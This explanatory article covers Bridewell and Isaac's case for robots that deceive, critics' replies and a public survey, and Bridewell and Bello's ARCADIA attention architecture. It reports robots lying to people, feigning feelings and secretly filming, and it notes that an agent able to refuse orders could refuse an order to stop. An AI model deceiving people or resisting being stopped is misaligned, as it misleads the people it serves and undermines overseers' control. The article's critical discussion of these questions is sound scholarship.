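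Isaac and Bridewell reserve the term "deception proper" for cases in which an ulterior motive outranks the standing norms, as when a salesman puts selling the car above being truthful. Politeness is itself a standing norm, so Alistair's white lie is a compromise between two norms and not deception proper. The same is true of a robot that praises a haircut out of politeness. This is a problem for the chapter, because its most appealing examples of helpful deception are not deception in the strict sense, and the salesman's pitch, which is, does not make anyone want a robot that can do the same. Isaac and Bridewell can answer that the chapter defends speech that is "technically" deceptive, a broader category, but then its title is more provocative than much of its argument.

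In the second part of the post, Bridewell and Isaac applied the idea of ranked norms to politics. In their example, two siblings argue over how many people attended a presidential inauguration, and official numbers don't settle the argument. The brother may be defending norms of loyalty to his side, which a single fact is unlikely to change. Bridewell and Isaac advised people in such disputes to ask first whether they disagree about facts, norms or how the norms are ranked.

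Isaac and Bridewell conclude from the same account that people should judge a robot by its ulterior motive, not by whether its statements are true. A lie told to save a life may be good, and a true statement made to sell a worn-out car may be bad. They hold that this standard makes deceptive robots compatible with the leading proposals for making robots behave ethically.

In the interview, Bridewell said that the most important step was to train computer scientists and roboticists in ethics, so that they understand the social effects of what they build. He also wanted them to look beyond the rules and consequences that dominate machine ethics, to Aristotle's virtue ethics and Buddhist thought. When the interviewer worried about machines that put false beliefs into people's brains, Bridewell objected to the description. "We are never forced to believe what we are told," he said. He added that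 people consider the source, context and content, whether they are listening to a car salesperson or a robot.

### Critics and public opinion

In *Robot Betrayal*, John Danaher of the University of Galway cites the chapter and divides robot deception into three kinds. In external state deception, a robot misleads someone about the world outside itself, like the robot that misdirects the murderer. In superficial state deception, it appears to have a capacity or feeling it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity it has, such as a camera that is recording.

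Danaher argues that superficial state deception is best not considered deception, which puts him at odds with Bridewell's remark about robots that signal emotions. He is most concerned about hidden state deception, which he regards as a form of betrayal that calls for special protections. Isaac and Bridewell's argument doesn't require robots to hide what they can do, and they could condemn a robot for its motive if it secretly filmed people. But that answer works only if the robot itself represents the motive. If a manufacturer built in the recording as a routine function, the ulterior motive would belong to the company, and an inspection of the robot's goals would find nothing wrong.

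Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, take a similar point much further. They argue that deception does not require intent, so a robot deceives people if its looks and behavior lead them to think that it understands or cares about them. The Sharkeys judge such deception by its harm, and they worry most about vulnerable people who come to rely on robots for care and companionship. They suggest legislation and a way of assessing robots for sensitive uses.

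Their objection bears on the premise that robots must communicate as people do, because humanlike communication creates the illusion. An ethics based on motives also misses this kind of harm, which a robot can do without any ulterior motive. Bridewell could repeat that listeners are free to weigh what a robot tells them. That is a fair reply for a healthy adult at a car lot, but it is much less convincing for someone with dementia, who may not be able to keep in mind that the source is a machine. Even healthy adults may trust robots too readily. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on the difficulty of informed consent to social robots, cites research on people trusting robots too much in emergency evacuations. Bridewell's call for ethical training answers the Sharkeys better, because developers can anticipate harms that no robot intends. Neither he nor Isaac appears to have replied to these critics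 in print.

A survey of almost 500 people, published in 2024, tested how the public reacts to Danaher's three kinds of deception. In one scenario, a robot carer told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon. In another, a housekeeping robot filmed a visitor without her knowledge. In the third, a factory robot complained about the work as though it could feel pain.

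Participants generally approved of the carer's lie. They rated the secret filming as the most deceptive behavior and approved of it least. They found the factory robot about as deceptive as the carer, but only 27.1% thought its lie was acceptable, according to the Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024). Those who did explained it as a way to connect with the human workers. Most participants rejected this reason, which is very close to Isaac's own for wanting robots that can deceive.

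The approval of the carer's lie supports the premise that deception can help, even by a robot. The reaction to the factory robot counts against the claim that robots should express themselves as people do. However, the study used only one story for each kind of deception, and the stories differed in other ways. The carer's lie spared a sick woman grief, while the factory robot's complaints brought little benefit to anyone. A robot that feigned sympathy to calm a frightened child might have won more approval. Participants also judged written scenarios, not robots they worked with. The Cyprus Mail reports that in earlier studies, people trusted robots less after learning that the robots had lied, which is a problem for Isaac's hope that white lies would bring robots and people closer together.

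*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) treats deception by machines that seem human as a matter of degree, and its sources include studies of people's friendships with chatbots such as Replika. Isaac and Bridewell wrote about what a robot says and why it says it, but a companion chatbot can mislead a user about its nature without saying anything false.

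Survey participants usually blamed third parties, such as the developers, for a robot's lies, according to *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), the publisher's account of the results. Bridewell had likewise put training for developers ahead of any rule for the robots themselves.

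## What have he and Paul Bello built and argued at the Naval Research Laboratory?

Paul Bello earned his doctorate in cognitive science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where he also studied computing and philosophy. He formerly directed the cognitive science program at the Office of Naval Research, and by 2017 he headed the Interactive Systems Section at the Naval Research Laboratory. His interests include consciousness and moral agency. He and Bridewell designed ARCADIA, which stands for Adaptive, Reflective Cognition in an Attention-Driven Integrated Architecture.

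Bridewell and Bello use "attention" as psychologists do, to mean selecting some contents for further mental processing at the expense of others. The neural networks behind language models also have an operation called attention, which calculates how much each part of the input should count when the network processes another part. That operation can give every part some weight at once, whereas ARCADIA selects one item at a time.

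In *Incremental Object Perception in an Attention-Driven Cognitive Architecture*, Bridewell and Bello (2015) explained why they wanted a new architecture. Attention connects perception, thought and action in people, but the best-studied architectures had no unified account of it. Some also start from symbols, so a model is given the fact that a red square is on the left and doesn't have to find it. ARCADIA instead starts from the pixels of a video.

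### One item at a time

ARCADIA consists of components, programs that each do one job, such as finding shapes in an image or storing objects in memory. They run in parallel and can work by any method, but they all post their results in a common format to a shared space called accessible content. Bridewell and Bello assumed, "subject to revision", that this space corresponds to what a person is conscious of and could report. Nothing outside a component can inspect its work, just as people cannot observe most of their own mental processing. Much of this structure resembles the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

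Suppose a cross appears on a screen that ARCADIA is monitoring. On the first cycle, one component finds the cross's outline and outputs a "proto-object", a patch of the image that may turn out to be an object. On the second cycle, another component marks the patch's location as a candidate for attention.

ARCADIA then chooses its focus of attention by going down a priority list, which the researchers write for each task. If nothing on the list outranks the proposed location, that location becomes the focus, and ARCADIA broadcasts it to every component.

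On the third cycle, most components continue as before, but one responds only to a location in focus. It combines the patch's color, size and position into a single representation called an "object file". New object files rank high on the list, so this one becomes the next focus. On the fourth cycle, other components check whether the object is new and store it in visual short-term memory, which holds up to four objects.

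ARCADIA empties accessible content after every cycle. Anything that the components don't produce again is lost, so an object that never gets attention leaves no lasting record. Each cycle stands for 25 milliseconds of human processing, so researchers can compare a model's timing with an experiment's.

### Missing a square in plain sight

*Inattentional Blindness in a Coupled Perceptual–Cognitive System* (Bridewell and Bello, 2016) opens with a study in which a brightly dressed clown rode a unicycle across a courtyard. Only 25% of the people talking on cell phones noticed him, compared with more than half of the others walking through. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible object while attending to something else. If human attention works as ARCADIA does, ARCADIA should fail in the same way.

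Bridewell and Bello modeled an experiment by the psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock. Participants looked at a point on a screen, where a cross appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern that wiped out the afterimage. They judged which of the cross's two lines was longer. On the third trial, a black square appeared next to the cross without warning, and roughly a quarter failed to see it. In the next three trials, they judged the lines and also reported any other objects. In the last three, they ignored the lines and only looked for other objects, and almost everyone saw the square.

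At 25 milliseconds per cycle, ARCADIA had eight cycles to deal with the display. When it had to do both jobs, it attended to the square on cycles 2 and 3 and to the cross on cycles 4 and 5. It then compared the lines and memorized the answer on cycles 6 and 7. It finished within the eight cycles, so a shortage of time cannot explain the blindness.

Bridewell and Bello's explanation is inhibition. People who expect the cross in the center of the screen have reason to suppress the rest of the screen, and a component added to the model for this task does the same. If the component lifts the suppression as soon as the model has compared the lines, the model goes on to the square and stores it. If the component takes several cycles longer, attention returns to the cross, and the square disappears before the model has built an object file for it.

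The mechanism is plausible, but the researchers chose the setting that produced each outcome. Nothing in the model determines who will be slow to lift the suppression, so it does not predict that a quarter of people will miss the square. The model also leaves out the first two trials, which lead participants to expect only the cross.

Psychologists disagree about whether people in such experiments fail to see the object or see it and immediately forget it. Bridewell and Bello describe their model as failing to perceive the square explicitly. But ARCADIA posts the square's proto-object to accessible content, which they had provisionally equated with the contents of consciousness. On that reading, the model is briefly aware of the square and then forgets it. In the 2016 paper, they set consciousness aside as a subject that "continues to elude computational modeling."

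### Keeping track of moving objects

In a multiple-object tracking experiment, a screen shows several identical disks. A few change color to mark them as targets, then all the disks look the same again and move around for some seconds. The participant then has to say which ones were the targets, and can tell the disks apart only by their movements.

ARCADIA's first model of this task used attention mainly to register the targets at the start. A component then updated their positions without attention, by matching each target to the disk nearest its last known position. In *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Multiple Object Tracking*, Bello, Bridewell and Wasylyshyn (2016) ran the model 240 times with 16 disks on the screen. It correctly identified 82% of the targets at the slowest speed and 33% at the fastest. It identified 87% when the disks stayed at least a diameter apart and 28%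 when they could collide.

People also find fast and crowded targets difficult. But they do worse as the number of targets rises, while the model was about as accurate with four targets as with one. Bello and colleagues took the model's steady accuracy as a sign of robust tracking, though they also say any adequate theory has to explain why people get worse.

The next version used attention throughout the task. In *Goal-Directed Deployment of Attention in a Computational Model* (2017), Lovett, Bridewell and Bello had ARCADIA attend to any target that came close to another disk. Attention allows the model to calculate the target's direction from its last few positions and predict where it will be if another disk covers it. The model can do this for only one target at a time.

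They tested it on an experiment by Luu and Howe, in which 15 people tracked two or four targets among eight disks for 5.5 seconds. On predictable trials, the disks moved in straight lines and turned only at the edge of the display. On unpredictable trials, they also changed direction at random every 300 to 600 milliseconds. Luu and Howe had adjusted the speed for each participant to give about 75% accuracy on the predictable trials. Participants did better on predictable trials than on unpredictable ones, but only when there were two targets.

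The table shows the model's accuracy on similar videos, after a similar adjustment of speed.

| Number of targets | Predictable motion | Unpredictable motion |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 79.8% | 68.9% |
| Four | 75.3% | 72.4% |

As in the human data, the difference was statistically significant only with two targets. According to Lovett and colleagues, with four targets, several are often in danger at once and the model can attend to only one. It loses many of the others in overlaps it never attended to, where a predictable path cannot help. Adjusting the speed also brought the model closer to people than the 2016 version was. For accuracy to reach about 75%, the disks had to move half as fast with four targets as with two.

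This is better evidence for ARCADIA than the experiment with the square, because the pattern came from targets competing for attention rather than from a setting the researchers switched to get each result. The model still had three adjustable parameters. Its 15 "participants" were also the same program run on different videos, so the test cannot explain why some people track better than others.

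In 2019, Lovett, Bridewell and Bello published "Selection enables enhancement", a journal article on the tracking model. In 2021 they generalized the approach into a framework with three mechanisms in *Selection, Engagement, & Enhancement*. Selection picks out an item, engagement tags it as relevant or irrelevant to the task, and enhancement raises sensitivity to relevant items and lowers it for irrelevant ones. The framework changed how they interpreted ARCADIA. In *Combining Perception with Structured Knowledge for Rich Causal Reasoning*, Bello (2023) wrote that attention is the combined effect of several mechanisms over a short period, and that choosing a focus on each cycle is not necessarily the same as attending.

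ARCADIA tracks each target with its own pointer, or index, an idea from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Ayare and Srivastava (2024) challenge this assumption in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*. They point out that people can be good at saying which disks are targets but poor at saying which target is which. That would be odd if the mind kept a separate pointer to each one, and they built a rival model that tracks targets without pointers. Attention could still help in tracking crowded targets, as ARCADIA proposes, even without pointers.

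O'Neill, Bridewell and Bello also used ARCADIA to model memory (*Time-Based Resource Sharing in ARCADIA*, 2018). The model had to memorize letters while reading digits aloud. Like people, it remembered fewer letters when the digits came faster, but it did not reproduce the human tendency to recall the first and last items best.

In *A Novel Architectural Method for Producing Dynamic Gaze Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions* (2022), Briggs, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues connected ARCADIA to a robot's control system to direct the robot's gaze while the robot learned about objects. In a pilot study, they examined whether this gaze made people more confident that the robot had learned each object correctly.

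### Why attention might matter for responsibility

In *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, published in 2017, Bello and Bridewell moved from studying what people notice to studying what they can be responsible for. AI researchers commonly define a rational agent as one that chooses the action it expects to score best on some performance measure, given what it knows. Lawyers and philosophers expect more of an agent, because they want to know whether it can be held responsible for its actions.

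The case of Kenneth Parks shows the difference. While asleep, he drove to his wife's parents' home, found a knife, attacked them and killed his mother-in-law. A court acquitted him because his actions were unconscious and involuntary, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict. Parks drove a car and searched for a weapon, so he would seem to count as an intelligent agent under AI definitions, which cannot distinguish him from a man who did the same things awake.

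Bello and Bridewell tried to capture the difference by distinguishing three levels of control, which they numbered from 0 to 2:

- **Control 0, the thermostat:** a fixed rule maps each situation to a response. The designer has settled in advance what the system can represent and what it should do. Bello and Bridewell put nearly all AI systems that act in the world at this level or above it, and only a few of them above it.
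- **Control 1, the deer:** thirst draws a deer to a stream, but the smell of a bear gives her a reason to run. What she does depends partly on how far away safety is and on what catches her attention. An agent at this level can consider what might happen when its existing knowledge does not settle the matter. Soar reaches this level when it simulates its options in a substate.
- **Control 2, the person:** the agent can think about the norms that guide its behavior, choose whether to follow them and stick to its choice.

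Their example of the last level is a hungry man who has forgotten his wallet and sees a sandwich on a shop counter. He might take it without thinking, or remember that stealing is wrong and walk away. He might also reason that taking it would be stealing only because he has no permission. Buying it would give him permission, but so would an agreement to pay later, so he can offer to pay the shopkeeper later. Or he can decide to break the norm and steal it.

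The man can reason this way because he represents the norm explicitly. A program built to minimize costs always follows that principle and never examines it. If it represented "minimize costs" as a norm, it could compare that norm with others and set it aside when there was good reason. Bridewell and Isaac's robots need the same ability, since a speaker cannot rank politeness above truthfulness without representing both.

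An agent can make a choice and then fail to carry it out because it gets distracted. Suppose a woman decides to eat healthily, but then walks into the nearest cafe, notices she is hungry and buys a donut because the cafe has nothing else. She could have protected her decision by avoiding the cafe or by adopting the explicit goal of not buying a donut. Similarly, someone trying to write can close a window to block street noise, or mentally rehearse a song to keep out an unwelcome thought. To do these things, an agent must know how its actions will affect its own attention.

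### How far the argument goes

Bello and Bridewell list six features that together are enough for a rich capacity for attention:

1. It is limited and selective.
2. It can turn inward, to thoughts, or outward, to the world.
3. Something can capture it, or the agent can direct it on purpose.
4. It favors some mental processing over other processing.
5. It helps to integrate mental processing.
6. It helps to bring contents into consciousness.

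They credit Soar with the first three but not the sixth. A Soar agent has nothing like awareness of the norms that guide it, so it cannot examine or veto an action as Parks could have if he had been awake.

Much of the argument depends on the sixth feature. Parks could hardly have driven a car without selecting some information and ignoring the rest, so in an ordinary sense he was paying attention to the road, but he lacked conscious access to what he was doing. His case therefore shows that responsibility needs consciousness, or something that plays its part. Unless conscious access depends on attention, the case doesn't show that responsibility needs attention. Bello and Bridewell argued for the six features in a 2016 paper, "A Theory of Attention for Cognitive Systems", and here they take them "at face value". A reader who rejects the sixth feature can accept everything they write about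 Parks and still doubt the claim in the title.

The title is also a stronger claim than Bello and Bridewell defend in the article. They list a thermostat as an agent, if only because it acts, though it has no attention in their sense. In the conclusion they restate their claim as "there is no human-level agency without control of attention," which their discussion of norms and distractions supports much better. People can't consider every norm and every consequence at once, so they need a way to direct their thoughts to the relevant ones. A machine with far more computing power might not need a narrow focus like ours. Bello and Bridewell could answer that no machine can consider everything in an open-ended world, but their examples all concern people and animals.

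Bello and Bridewell admit several gaps. They do not explain how an agent represents itself as the one acting. For example, a student who raises her hand among many others knows that the arm is hers and that she raised it. The omission matters because this knowledge was presumably part of what Parks lacked. They also do not explain how an action under consideration becomes consciously available or how it turns into an intention. They wrote that they were pursuing these questions with ARCADIA, and in 2020 they published an article on consciousness and intentional action.

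Even a complete account of control would not settle when to hold a machine responsible. Young children can be aware of a rule and choose to break it, but courts do not treat them as adults. Bello and Bridewell want an agent that can "choose to do otherwise" when someone instructs it to carry out a task. Such an agent could refuse an order to do harm, but it could also refuse an order to stop, and the article offers no way to ensure that it chooses well.

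### From breaking norms to judging blame

Bello's 2023 report covers a laboratory project that ran from October 2019 to September 2022. The project aimed to have ARCADIA watch a video of people interacting, detect when someone broke a norm and decide how much blame to assign. Bello is the report's only author, but it builds on ARCADIA papers he wrote with Bridewell.

The blame model follows a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle. An observer first asks whether someone caused the bad outcome, and whether they did so intentionally. If they acted intentionally, their reasons affect how much the observer blames them. If not, the observer asks whether they had a duty to prevent the outcome and whether they could have. ARCADIA works through these questions by changing its attentional priorities at each step to look for the next piece of information it needs. For example, when it reads that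 a man wanted to stop someone from damaging Molly's car, it picks out "wanted to prevent" as a reason and judges it to be good.

Bello compared the model's judgments with those people had made about the same stories in an earlier study, and called the results "excellent". But the model saw only images of written sentences, which gave it the relevant facts in short pieces. It also used rules about matters such as damage to cars to decide which reasons were good. The test shows that ARCADIA can revise its blame in the order that Malle's theory predicts. Doing so is much easier than working out from a scene what someone intended.

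A separate demonstration did use video, showing ARCADIA an overhead view of traffic in which a police officer stops a speeding driver and calls for backup. A second officer ignores the call and also fails to stop another speeder, who is about to hit a law-abiding driver. The first officer leaves to prevent the collision, and the original speeder escapes. ARCADIA recognized the broken norms and stored them in a new memory for events.

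When it searched that memory for moments that might have gone differently, it ranked the first officer's departure above the second officer's failures, because officers rarely leave the scene of a crime. Rarity may explain why an event comes to mind, but it is a poor way to judge blame. In this case, the first officer had a good reason to leave, and the second was negligent twice.

Bello had planned to join the two parts so that ARCADIA could assign blame from video. The project ran short of time and suffered "a major loss of personnel" in its last year, and he did not finish the work. He still saw a use for the work in teams of people and machines, where a machine could blame a teammate who broke a norm and take that into account in later interactions.

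ARCADIA's code is publicly available on Bridewell's profile, wbridewell, along with several working models. No ARCADIA publication later than Bello's report has been found, although Bello and Bridewell were still writing together in 2024.
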